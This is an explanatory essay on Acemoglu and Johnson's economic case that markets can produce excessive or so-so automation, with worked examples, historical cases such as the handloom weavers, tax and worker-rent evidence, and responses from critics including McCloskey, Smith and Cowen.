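# Acemoglu and Johnson's case against leaving automation choices to the market

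## The market defence of automation and the challenge to it

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. Johnson was previously chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and Acemoglu has spent much of the past decade studying how machines affect wages.

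Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress* (2023) disputes the common view that nobody needs to decide which machines a society should have. On that view, firms buy profitable machines, customers buy the cheaper products, workers take the best jobs they can find, and almost everybody is richer in the long run. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that somebody always decides, and that the technologies a society develops depend on who holds power and on those people's vision of what technology is for and whom it should serve. Markets can then produce more automation than is good for society.

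### Automation and new tasks

Suppose a depot employs ten people to pack parcels by hand. The owner could install a line that folds, fills and tapes the boxes. This is automation, which moves tasks from workers to machines or software. Or the owner could buy testing equipment that lets the packers repair returned goods the depot used to scrap. Repair would be a new task, meaning work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage. Meanwhile, engineers and investors elsewhere are choosing whether to put money into better packing lines or better testing equipment, and choices like theirs set the direction of technology. Direction is distinct from speed, so if engineers improved packing lines twice as fast, the packers would only lose the packing sooner.

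Workplaces often automate tasks and create new ones at the same time. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, give the example of Henry Ford's car plants from the 1910s. The plants automated heavily, but mass production also created design, machine-operation and clerical work, and the industry hired more people. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks this overlap makes the distinction between automation and new tasks artificial. Interviewing Acemoglu for Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he objected that new tasks often come from machines. Acemoglu agreed, but said the two proceed at different rates and that automation ran ahead in some periods, such as when American manufacturers adopted robots.

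### The defence and its two claims

Defenders of the market argue that automation choices are acceptable because they arise from voluntary exchange and raise output. They tend to treat these as a single claim, although the first is about consent and the second is about efficiency.

The efficiency claim is that competition selects the technologies that create the most value. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey describes how this works in her Cato Institute review of *Power and Progress*. A large profit attracts imitators, who undercut the first firm, and the gain passes to customers, most of whom are also workers. Downtown department stores made fortunes until suburban malls copied them. Jeff Bezos then reinvented the mail-order catalogue, and others are now imitating him. McCloskey says that the world's living standards have improved by 3,000 percent after inflation over two centuries,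 and that even the poor workers who lost out in the short run gained enormously in the long run.

Acemoglu and Johnson accept the long-run improvement but deny that it was automatic. A figure for two whole centuries cannot settle whether it was, because that period had trade unions, public schooling and factory laws as well as free entry and cheap goods.

A second argument for the efficiency claim concerns knowledge, and its best-known advocate is the British science writer Matt Ridley. In a 2020 essay drawn from his book *How Innovation Works*, he argues that nobody can predict innovation and that governments cannot easily force it. Almost no one, he says, foresaw that search engines would be useful or profitable. Governments can slow innovation, however, and Ridley cites a 2012 study in which a medical device took about 21 months to get through the regulatory process in the United States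 and 70 in Germany. He elaborated in an interview with Nick Cater, in *The Science of Innovation*. A commissioner in charge of London's lunches would fail, he says, because he would lack the information that thousands of cafés gain by ordering slightly too much avocado and correcting the mistake the next day. Officials who set out to back new technology lack information too, and a worse problem is that they tend to fund whoever has influence with them. His example is Samuel Langley's aeroplane of 1903, which had a large government grant and crashed into the water days before the Wright brothers flew.

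Yet Ridley recommends that politicians make more use of prizes. He praises a $1.5 billion commitment from the Gates Foundation to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which he says produced three good vaccines and saved 700,000 lives. The scheme left the method open, but somebody first had to decide that the world needed more of that kind of technology. Setting a goal in this way is a mild form of what Acemoglu and Johnson mean by redirecting innovation.

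Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, applied the knowledge argument to the book in a review for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. In *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, Barthold (2023) notes that Acemoglu and Johnson praise Airbnb and denounce Kronos, a program that schedules employees in real time. He asks how developers working on data and AI could have created one without the other. He also cites the Haber-Bosch process, which gave the world both fertiliser and explosives, and earlier planners who, confident of their foresight, blocked the expansion of nuclear power. He concludes that "decentralized, unplanned, unsupervised innovation continues to improve life for everyone."

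Prediction is hard, and critics with other politics make this point too. The economist Paul Seabright would welcome carefully calibrated policy, but in *Things can only get better?* (2024) he also thinks that we can diagnose a technology's effects after it arrives and can hardly predict them before. This is a strong objection to having officials approve inventions one at a time, but a weaker one to changing broad incentives. Acemoglu and Johnson maintain that the tax code in the United States and many other countries taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms to replace them. Such a code pushes thousands of decisions towards automation without anyone having to forecast them. Johnson similarly told a Hoover Institution interviewer that policymakers already shape technology, through taxes among other things. A consistent defender of markets could reply by asking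 for a neutral tax code, and equal tax rates on labour and equipment are among the remedies that Acemoglu and Johnson propose.

The consent claim holds that if every purchase, hire and adoption is voluntary, nobody's rights are violated, whatever the overall outcome. Ridley's book makes a version of this claim, describing innovation as a free attempt "to satisfy freely expressed human desires", in a passage that the economist Donald Boudreaux reprinted with enthusiasm in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2020). McCloskey complains that Acemoglu and Johnson write as if the people who chose to seek work in industrial cities had gone there mindlessly. Barthold finds the same condescension in what he sees as their belief that ordinary people deep down want whatever progressive intellectuals want them to want. A review in City Journal points out that Acemoglu and Johnson's grimmest historical cases,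 including medieval feudalism and the digging of the Suez Canal, rested on government coercion. Those cases cannot refute the consent claim, because it applies only to free exchange.

Either claim can be true without the other. A machine might enrich a town on balance even though the people it displaced never agreed to it. A willing buyer and a willing seller can also strike a bargain that leaves the town poorer, as when a factory's smoke falls on its neighbours. Ridley's passage says people should be free to experiment "so long as they do not harm others", a condition that bears on both claims. The packers are not parties to the sale of the packing line, and whether the sale meets Ridley's condition depends largely on whether losing their jobs to the line counts as harm.

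### The productivity bandwagon

Even a sound efficiency claim would concern only the total value that an economy produces. To say that workers share in the total takes a further argument. Acemoglu and Johnson call the belief in it the productivity bandwagon. (The business school at their own university muddies the term: MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?* applies it to the happy outcome, in which technology does help workers. Here it means the belief.)

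According to the market defence of automation, new technology raises wages by raising output per worker. Because each worker produces more, employers want more workers and bid against one another to hire them.

Acemoglu and Johnson locate the main fault in the second step. An employer deciding whether to hire looks at marginal productivity, the amount that one more worker would add, rather than average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of employees. The two can move in opposite directions, as they do in the depot under some simple assumptions. The depot earns $2 for each parcel, and a packer working by hand packs 100 a day. The packing line handles 1,200 a day by itself and takes up the floor where the packing benches stood, so each employee can add only 30 awkwardly shaped parcels. With the testing equipment instead, each employee produces $260 a day from a mixture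 of packing and repairs. These figures exclude the cost of the equipment.

| Depot with ten workers | Revenue per day | Average per worker | Added by an eleventh worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing by hand | $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Packing line (automation) | $3,000 | $300 | $60 |
| Testing equipment (new tasks) | $2,600 | $260 | $260 |

At a wage of $150 a day, the owner of the hand-packing depot would hire an eleventh person. Once the line is in, the owner would rather let people go. If two workers stay on to mind it, revenue is $2,520 and average productivity has risen more than sixfold, to $1,260, but a third worker would add only $60, which is less than the wage. Acemoglu makes this point with a joke in Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity*. The factory of the future employs a man to feed a dog and a dog to keep the man away from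 the machines. Output per employee is very high, but the factory would produce just as much without the man.

Economists have had a respectable reason to expect the average and marginal productivity of labour to move together. A standard textbook formula for a whole economy, the Cobb-Douglas production function, writes output as Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labour, A is the state of technology and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Marginal productivity is then (1−a)·Y/L, a constant fraction of the average, so the formula assumes that any rise in output per worker raises wages in the same proportion. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note that other assumptions give the same result, for instance constant returns to scale together with a cost of capital that does not change with firms' demand for it. They say that the two measures need not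 move together in general, and that automation widens the gap between them.

Automation does not have to lower wages. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. In Acemoglu's model, automation raises output and always cuts the labour share, so wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger. If output per worker rises by 10 percent, the average wage rises by 4.5 percent when the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent, but falls by 1 percent when the share falls to 54 percent. Automation that makes goods much cheaper can therefore help workers, because the industry expands or its customers spend their savings elsewhere, which increases demand for workers in the jobs that remain. Wages are most at risk when machines displace workers but save little, which Acemoglu and Johnson call so-so automation.

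Acemoglu and Johnson also see a weakness in the third step. Even when an extra worker is worth more to employers, pay may not rise if employers can coerce their workers or if workers cannot bargain for a share of the gains.

The economics blogger Noah Smith wonders whether the productivity bandwagon, the idea that rising productivity lifts wages, might be true. In Noahpinion's *Book review* he points out that the book's two main periods of stagnant wages, early industrial Britain and the United States since the 1970s, also had sluggish productivity growth, so perhaps wages stalled because productivity did. But widespread so-so automation would also produce weak productivity and weak wages together, so the coincidence alone favours neither explanation. Cowen made a broader objection to Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler, saying that the whole period since the Industrial Revolution shows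 automation bringing prosperity. Acemoglu answered that the long record mixes automation with everything else that happened, including new tasks, to which he relates 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do today. That is a fair reply, but for the same reason national wage figures cannot show that automation held wages down. The evidence has to come from particular industries, places and groups of workers.

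### From the task model to the 2026 book

Acemoglu had been looking for that kind of evidence before he wrote the book. In 2018 he and the economist Pascual Restrepo published the model behind most of the argument. It treats production as a range of tasks, some of which capital can perform. Automation expands the set of tasks capital can perform, while new tasks add work in which people have the advantage. Two empirical papers followed, one on American labour markets exposed to industrial robots (2020) and one on automation's role in wage inequality (2022).

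Together, Acemoglu and Johnson added politics to the argument. In *Power and Progress*, a lecture given some months before the book, Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) name two building blocks: the "bandwagon" that carries productivity gains to workers is not automatic, and the direction of technology is a choice over which people struggle. The second follows naturally from the first, because anyone who believes that all productivity growth eventually reaches workers has little reason to care which kind of machine comes next.

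In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, which he wrote alone and published in August 2026, Acemoglu moves the argument into political philosophy. In a sentence that Cowen read back to him, he claims that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity". In the book, he blames liberalism's crisis partly on its failure to cope with disruption from digital technology, and weighs freedom from interference against nondomination, which is protection from other people's unchecked power.

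McCloskey reads *Power and Progress* as a case for letting the state select technologies, and Barthold reads it similarly. Their reading has some support, since the Irish Times (2023) lists the book's instruments as taxes, subsidies, regulation, agenda setting and breaking up the largest technology companies. But Acemoglu and Johnson want to change the terms on which private firms choose technologies, and they expect those firms to keep making the choices. Acemoglu told Cowen in July 2026 that he is "100 percent not" against automation, which spares people back-breaking work, but that he worries about an economy that does little besides automate. He also does not want a regulator to decide which AI systems are good for workers. He would start with the ambitions of technology companies and give public policy a supporting role, which is a milder position than he and Johnson took in their 2023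 essay, where they listed five steps for governments.

Both sides accept markets and a good deal of automation. They disagree over who chooses the direction of technology, and over whether the fact that firms, workers and customers freely adopt a machine is enough to justify the consequences.

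## How powerful groups influence which technologies get built

Acemoglu and Johnson think that the direction of technology depends on whose ideas get heard. People with wealth, office or past success have access to ministers and investors and can argue for their vision. If enough influential people come to share it, the vision starts to look like common sense, and money goes into the technologies that fit it. Those technologies enrich some groups more than others, and the groups that gain have more influence over which technologies get built next.

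*Power and Progress* illustrates this with Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. That success made him famous, and in the 1880s French investors paid for him to try again in Panama, where he insisted on a sea-level canal without locks. Thousands of workers died, the project collapsed and the investors lost their money. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of this to his persuasiveness and his faith in his own plan. A review for the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects that they underplay the unusual circumstances in which he worked. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, adds in his review *Economists Being Economists* that the politicians and investors whom Lesseps won over also stood to gain.

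The claim that powerful groups influence which technologies get built is hard to test, because Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives. If two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Noah Smith, in his Noahpinion review, objects that this definition makes it impossible to rule out power as the cause. He also dislikes putting persuasion in the same category as slavery and feudalism, especially as Acemoglu and Johnson admit that luck plays a large part in which ideas catch on. A fair test has to identify the powerful group by something other than its success, such as votes, legal privileges or armed men.

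### Medieval farming

Medieval farmers gained better ploughs, better crop rotations and many more mills, yet Acemoglu and Johnson say in the book that peasants, who were close to 90 percent of the population, saw almost no benefit. Lords and the Church took the surplus. Churchmen supported this arrangement with a vision of society as made up of those who prayed, those who fought and those who worked.

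Lords could also stop people from building machines. In 1191 a dean named Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds to grind his own corn. Abbot Samson, whose abbey owned mills, feared that the townspeople would take their grain to Herbert, and ordered his men to pull the windmill down. Herbert demolished it before they arrived.

Smith treats the lords' extraction from peasants as simply compulsion, and he seems right. The medieval case is good evidence that power affects who gains from a technology, and sometimes whether anyone may use it. It is weak evidence for the influence of persuasion, because an abbot who could send men to pull down a windmill did not need to persuade its owner.

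### The handloom weavers

English cotton weavers lived in a society with much freer markets. From the 1770s, new machines made spinning so productive that the country had far more yarn than its weavers could use, and between about 1780 and 1800 families weaving on handlooms at home earned good money. Then factory owners began to install power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson use wage and employment figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. The wages are in old pence (d), 240 to the pound.

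| British cotton workers | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers' weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Factory workers' weekly pay | 121d | 124d |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

After allowing for prices, weavers' pay more than halved in these 14 years and ended at about a quarter of its level in the good times. By 1820 weavers earned a fifth less than factory workers. (Acemoglu and Johnson put the gap at more than 25 percent, and the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) also gives 25 percent, but on these figures that is how much more the factory workers earned.)

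The weavers had little political power. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The law prevented workers from bargaining collectively, but the government did not intervene when factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a rival. In 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support political reform, many of them angry about weavers' pay, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the machinery did not make the fall in demand for labour or the harshness of the factories inevitable, and that these "were choices".

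Acemoglu and Johnson's figures are also consistent with another cause of the fall in weavers' pay. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and the early power looms were hardly faster than a person working at home. Yet by 1815 average pay across the cotton industry had already dropped from 200d to 150d a week, while factory pay stayed roughly level. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so people kept joining the trade. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and power looms caused more of it later.

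Most weavers could not vote in the 1790s either, yet they prospered, because machines had taken over spinning, which made weavers more valuable, but had not yet taken over weaving. Political weakness helps explain why weavers could not protect themselves once demand for their work fell, but not why demand fell. Smith points out that Chinese garment workers' wages soared while they used descendants of these British machines, and that incomes in Bangladesh, which relies heavily on the same industry, have tripled since 1990. His examples count against blaming the machinery alone, although Acemoglu and Johnson could fairly answer that they do not blame it alone.

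Spinners once had a choice between two machines. The spinning jenny was small enough for a family to use at home, whereas the water-frame belonged in a factory. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to Parliament that jennies were in the hands of the poor and the patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich. For weaving, the 2024 paper names no comparable alternative to the power loom that investors could have backed. The history of the power loom therefore shows who suffered from a technology more clearly than it shows powerful people selecting it.

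### The frontier in the Nobel lecture

Acemoglu has since combined power and vision in a single model. In the published version of his prize lecture (Acemoglu 2025, *Nobel Lecture*), he describes a graph with the welfare of the poor on the horizontal axis and the welfare of the rich on the vertical axis. A curve, which he calls the utility-technology possibilities frontier, marks the best combinations that society can reach with the policies and technologies available to it. Moving up and to the left along the curve gives the rich more and the poor less. The curve bends back near its ends because a group that takes too much, or automates too much, shrinks output until the group itself is worse off.

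The whole curve can also shift outwards or inwards. A powerful group may prefer a lower curve on which it gets a larger share, so it may block a useful invention. Suppose an elite receives 10 a year under the old technology. The new one would give it 12 a year, but with a 50% chance that it loses power after the first year and receives 6 a year from then on. Acemoglu's formula implies that the elite will block the invention if it values next year's income more than two-thirds as much as this year's. A more patient elite is more likely to block it, because it cares more about the future power it could lose. Acemoglu thinks such fears led the Russian and Habsburg empires to resist railways and factories.

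When nobody blocks innovation, the model still has to say which technology people develop. It gives the answer as the value of α, between 0 and 1, that maximises

Y − BΓ(α), where B = B̄(1−κ)(1−η).

Y is total output, and α is the capital intensity of production. Before taxes and other transfers, the owners of capital receive the share α of output and workers receive 1 − α. Γ(α) is the cost of developing a technology with that capital intensity, and B̄ is a constant that scales this cost. The other two terms make capital-intensive technology look cheaper. κ is a subsidy to it, and η is a bias towards it in researchers' vision.

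To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose that B̄ is 1, only three technologies are available, and owners bear the full development cost, directly or through taxes.

| α | Output | Development cost | Workers receive | Owners keep | Total after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 20 | 64.8 | 23.2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 40 | 57 | 17 | 74 |

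With no subsidy and no bias, B is 1 and innovators choose 0.3, which gives the highest total. A subsidy of κ = 0.5 halves the cost they see, so they compare 95, 98 and 94 and choose 0.4. Owners gain 3.2 and workers lose 5.2. If innovators are also biased, with η = 0.5, B falls to 0.25. They then compare 97.5, 103 and 104 and choose 0.5, which leaves both workers and owners worse off than with no subsidy and no bias.

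Acemoglu distinguishes between the effects of power and vision on outcomes like these. He says that unequal power typically tilts the frontier in favour of the powerful without lowering it, whereas a biased vision can shift the frontier inwards and waste output. A plausible reason is that people pursuing their own interests stop automating when more of it would cost them money, while people with a mistaken belief carry on, as Lesseps did in Panama. The distinction is not always clear. In the example, the subsidy alone wastes 2 units of output. Whether Acemoglu would call that a move along the frontier or an inward shift depends on whether the owners had a less wasteful way of taking income from workers, such as a flat tax on each worker.

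However, the formula does not distinguish power from vision, because κ and η enter it in the same way. A bias of 0.5 with no subsidy would also have led innovators to choose 0.4. Acemoglu assumes a value for η rather than measuring it, and he thinks it is large because of his reading of recent history. He argues that since about 1980, deregulation, better-organised business lobbies and weaker unions have moved the United States along the frontier towards the rich, and new technology has then tilted the frontier further that way. Technology companies favoured automation partly because large firms would pay for it, and partly because their leaders tended to see workers as dispensable and prone to error. He thinks the same vision could lead to excessive automation with AI and shift the frontier inwards, while pro-worker AI, which lets workers do new or more skilled work, could move it outwards.

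### Carmakers and business-school managers

If firms have a choice, some of them should use similar machines differently. Acemoglu said on Conversations with Tyler that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs to create many new tasks when they brought in robots, while American carmakers did not. Smith replies that wages in Japanese manufacturing have been falling since the early 1990s, while American wages merely stagnated. A country's wages depend on much more than how its car plants organise work, so this does not refute the comparison, but it does make the Japanese approach look less likely to raise pay. All of these carmakers installed robots but designed different jobs around them, which is a narrower choice than which machines to invent.

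*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) gives much better evidence that beliefs matter. The researchers followed 1,300 listed American firms and 2,366 Danish firms that had appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time, and compared them with firms whose chief executives had no such degree. Five years after the appointment, pay was about 6 percent lower in the American firms than it would otherwise have been, and about 3 percent lower in the Danish ones. The labour share within the firm fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark. Profits rose, but the researchers found no change in output, investment or employment.

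Struggling firms might hire a business graduate to cut costs, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore looked separately at firms whose previous boss had retired or, in Denmark, died, and found similar results. In the United States they also used the number of outside directors with business degrees to predict whom a board would appoint after a retirement, and again pay fell. In Denmark they also studied how wages changed when foreign demand for a firm's products rose. Bosses without business degrees raised wages by 1.7 percent for every 10 percent increase in value added per worker, while those with business degrees passed on none of the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues think the cause is what business schools teach, particularly the idea that a manager's job is to maximise value for shareholders.

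In the terms of the Nobel lecture, these managers moved their firms along the frontier. As far as the researchers could check, the managers did not change the direction of technology, since Danish firms bought no more robots under business graduates than before. The study is good evidence that influential people's beliefs affect who gets the money, but it does not support the further claim that those beliefs affect which machines firms adopt.

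### Labour scarcity and the limits of choice

Labour scarcity may also explain the direction of technology, without any appeal to elite vision. When workers are scarce they are expensive, and firms look for machines to replace them. The economic historian John Habakkuk used this to explain why the American economy overtook the British one in the nineteenth century. Acemoglu told Cowen that he had found the argument intriguing for years and that new evidence had moved him towards it. In a recent paper with David Autor and others, he finds that a shortage of young people encourages innovation and raises income per head. He added that societies can still respond to scarcity well or badly.

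His Nobel model allows for this as well. In its simplest version, the level of α that maximises output rises with capital per worker, even if κ and η are both zero. Heavy automation therefore does not prove a biased vision. To detect one, a researcher would have to compare what innovators build when they face the same prices but hold different beliefs. The managers study has roughly this design, but it covers people who run firms rather than people who invent things, and its one direct measure of automation did not change.

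Smith doubts that innovators have a "menu of technologies" to choose from. He says that *Power and Progress* contains no example of a union or government pushing a company onto a different technological path to help workers. The American unions of the 1960s, which the book praises, demanded training so that workers could operate machines that would have been introduced anyway. He also doubts that inventors know in advance whether a machine will create more tasks than it automates. The jenny and the carmakers are a partial answer, since they show that people have sometimes had more than one way to mechanise the same work, but they don't show anybody choosing a technology because it was better for workers.

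Sarewitz shares the worry about corporate power but criticizes the book from the other side. He thinks it is a truism that a technology was not inevitable, and that this does not make any particular alternative plausible. In his view, nobody chooses technologies in the ordinary sense on the scale that affects wages, because they emerge from a tangle of institutions, interests and beliefs. He notes that in the book's own later chapters, worker-friendly technology appears when tight labour markets and workers' political power leave firms no choice but to adopt it.

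This weakens Acemoglu and Johnson's claim about power less than Sarewitz suggests, since they also think workers' power matters. It is a bigger problem for their claim about vision. If firms treat workers well only when they must, changing technology companies' ambitions, which is where Acemoglu now says he would start, will achieve little unless workers' bargaining position also improves.

### Open models and the concentration of AI

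The argument about vision is most worrying if a few companies control the technology, and Cowen doubts this will happen with AI. He told Acemoglu that many large American corporations already use open-source models, often Chinese ones, which by some accounts are only nine months behind the best proprietary systems. He thinks this market looks extraordinarily competitive, and he expects the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics.

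Acemoglu said he goes back and forth on this. He can imagine a future in which competitors copy models so easily that their makers gain little power, and the profits go to chipmakers such as Nvidia or to the companies that build applications. He put the probability of that outcome at "30 percent or so", but admitted he was making the number up. When Cowen asked why it was not 95 percent, Acemoglu replied that investors value the leading AI companies, and the companies spend, as if the winner will take most of the market, and that the United States and China are competing in the same spirit. He also thinks the method itself tends to centralise, because it gathers all the data it can into one general model. He would prefer more specialised models that use high-quality data for particular purposes.

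Cowen's objection is strong against the fear that one or two companies will dominate. It is weaker against concerns about the direction of technology, because competing companies may share the same vision. A dozen rival developers could all be trying to build a general replacement for human workers, and cheap open models would then spread that kind of AI faster. Outsiders with other ideas can also build on open models at low cost, but they still need customers, and an employer may find it more profitable to buy software that replaces its staff.

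## Why profitable automation can be bad for society

Software that replaces staff can be profitable for an employer and still leave society poorer. The employer compares the price of the software with the wages it saves. But when somebody does a job, society gives up whatever else that person could have been doing, and the wage can be a poor measure of that.

### The task model and a worked example

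In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, automation reduces demand for workers whose tasks machines take over (the displacement effect), but it also increases demand for labor by making production cheaper (the productivity effect). New tasks increase demand for labor too.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025) gives a formula for the balance between the two effects. In the formula's simplest form, and under their assumption about how easily one task can replace another, a group's wage changes by twice the difference between output growth and the share of the group's tasks that machines take over. If machines take 10 percent of the tasks and output rises by 4 percent, the wage falls by 12 percent. By the same logic, new tasks equal to 5 percent of the group's work would reduce the fall to 2 percent.

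Automation can lower one group's wage without being wasteful, since other people may gain more than the group loses. Whether it is wasteful depends on what the worker would do instead. Suppose a worker costs a firm $20 an hour, a machine can do the same work for $19, and the worker's time is worth $14 in its next best use. The firm gains $1 an hour by using the machine. But society loses $5, because it spends $19 of resources to free up time worth $14. The table shows how the result changes with different numbers, assuming that the worker moves to the next best job and earns what the time is worth there.

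| Machine's cost per hour | Worker's time elsewhere | Firm gains | Worker loses | Society gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | $14 | $1 | $6 | −$5 |
| $15 | $14 | $5 | $6 | −$1 |
| $8 | $14 | $12 | $6 | $6 |
| $19 | $20 | $1 | $0 | $1 |

Automation is so-so when it saves the firm little. It is excessive when the machine costs less than the wage but more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere. The $19 machine in the last row is so-so but not excessive, because the worker is just as productive in another job. The $15 machine is excessive even though it cuts the firm's costs by a quarter, which is too large a saving to be so-so.

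Acemoglu's usual example of so-so automation is the self-checkout kiosk. Dizikes (2022) quotes him as saying that kiosks will not change productivity "all that much" but will cost low-skilled service workers a good deal in wages. Whether kiosks are also excessive depends on what the cashiers do next. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, an article for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, Watson objects that the example leaves out the productive work cashiers can do once they are free. If their time is worth nearly as much elsewhere, he is right. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore need to explain the gap between $20 and $14, and they offer two main reasons.

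### Taxes

Suppose the government takes $6 of the $20 in tax, and the worker keeps $14 and values an hour at home at the same amount. If the $19 machine replaces this worker, who then stays at home, the firm gains $1, the worker is no worse off and the treasury loses $6. If the worker instead finds another job with the same pay and tax, the treasury still collects $6. Taxes on labour therefore cause excessive automation mainly when displaced people stop working.

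Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. It taxed equipment and software at about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, the best rates are higher for capital than for labour, at about 27 and 18 percent, partly because other faults in the labour market already hold employment down. Moving from the 2010s system to those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4.02 percent. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38 percent of consumption, because the people drawn into work give up time that they also valued.

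The 4.02 percent figure starts from the 10 percent rate of the 2010s, so it doesn't measure what a country would gain by abandoning the 5 percent rate. Brown's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'* summarises a later brief by the same economists, which contrasts a 25 percent rate on labour with 5 percent on capital. The brief estimates an employment gain of 5.85 percent, but from a different reform that would tax labour and capital more equally.

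Watson doubts that the tax code favours capital much. He cites the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that by 2018 labour taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes. But their comparison covers capital in general, while the 2020 paper's lowest rates are for equipment and software. Watson also defends full expensing, which lets firms deduct the whole price of a machine from taxable income in the year they buy it. He argues that this only treats machines the same way as wages, which firms can already deduct straight away.

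That is true of the firm's own tax bill. But the worker also pays tax on the wage, whereas full expensing, as Watson says, eliminates the tax on an investment that just breaks even. Investments that barely pay for themselves are the most likely to be so-so automation. Watson has a stronger argument when he says that taxing investment leaves workers with less equipment and eventually lower wages. He also cites a study of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007, which found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours, but did some harm to low-skilled workers.

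The US tax law of July 2025 made full expensing permanent for most equipment, after the 2017 version had begun phasing out. By the 2020 paper's reasoning, this strengthens the incentive to automate. The change matters less to firms that rent AI by subscription, because they could already deduct the fee immediately. Their tax advantage is that they pay no payroll tax on software.

### Worker rents

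The gap can exist without any tax. Some employers pay more than it takes to fill a job because they want staff to work hard and stay. Unions and licensing rules can also raise pay. The part of the wage above what the worker could get in the next best job is a worker rent, which is $6 in the example. Extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work doesn't count as rent. If the $6 only made up for a risk of injury, the $19 machine would be worth buying, because the worker who lost the extra pay would no longer face the risk.

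Among tasks that machines can do equally well, firms save the most by automating those with the highest wages, so they tend to pick the ones with the largest rents, meaning pay above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that society would want more people in those jobs. An employer stops hiring when another worker would add less than the wage, so an extra worker in a high-rent job would produce more than in the job they would otherwise have. Automation pushes people out of high-rent jobs into ones where they produce less.

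An economist will ask why the worker doesn't offer to stay for $18, since both sides would prefer that to the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo agree that fully efficient bargaining would remove the problem, but they assume that wages don't adjust enough. This assumption is plausible where the firm pays $20 to discourage shirking, since workers would shirk again at $18, or where a national union contract fixes the rate. It is less plausible for a small firm whose owner and staff can negotiate pay directly.

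To measure the loss, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that automation took between 1980 and 2016, based on how much each industry had adopted robots, specialised machinery and software, and how much of the industry's routine work each group did. They then compared how wages changed for lower-paid and higher-paid workers within each group. Workers near the bottom of a group's pay range should earn no rents, so the fall in their wages reflects only lower demand for their work. Any further fall among better-paid workers in the group reflects lost rents.

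For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages at the 30th percentile of a group fell by 15.3 percent, and the group's average wage fell by another 3.7 percent. This implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37 percent more than the alternatives, or 28 percent after adjusting for job quality. Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked at where people worked. Groups exposed to automation had moved out of the kinds of job that pay similar people more, that workers rarely quit, and whose loss hurts them most. From the combined evidence, they estimate a rent of about 35 percent. They attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation, and about a fifth of that to lost rents.

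Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculate that automation's cost savings raised total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by 3 percent over the 36 years, but that lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 percent of this gain. As a rough example, a worker might earn $20, which is 35 percent more than the $14.80 or so available elsewhere. If a machine saves 30 percent, the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo treat as typical, it does the same work for $14. The firm gains $6 and the worker loses $5.20, so society gains only 80 cents.

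The calculation depends heavily on the size of the rents. If they are 20 percent, they cancel 60 percent of the savings, and if they are 50 percent, automation would have reduced productivity. The finding that exposed workers lost unusually good jobs is therefore more certain than any estimate of how much the country gained. Even on the central estimate, automation as a whole was slightly beneficial, so the case is only against some automation.

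### Which technologies get invented

Firms can only buy machines that somebody has developed, so Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, extends the argument from adoption to research. He describes five distortions. Some technologies have externalities, meaning costs or benefits for people outside the transaction, and he treats lost worker rents as one of these. Some earn higher markups over cost, which attracts inventors whether or not the technology is more useful. Researchers may crowd into exciting or prestigious fields. Inventors have no reason to consider how their work affects inequality. And firms may fail to coordinate on a better approach that none of them would try alone.

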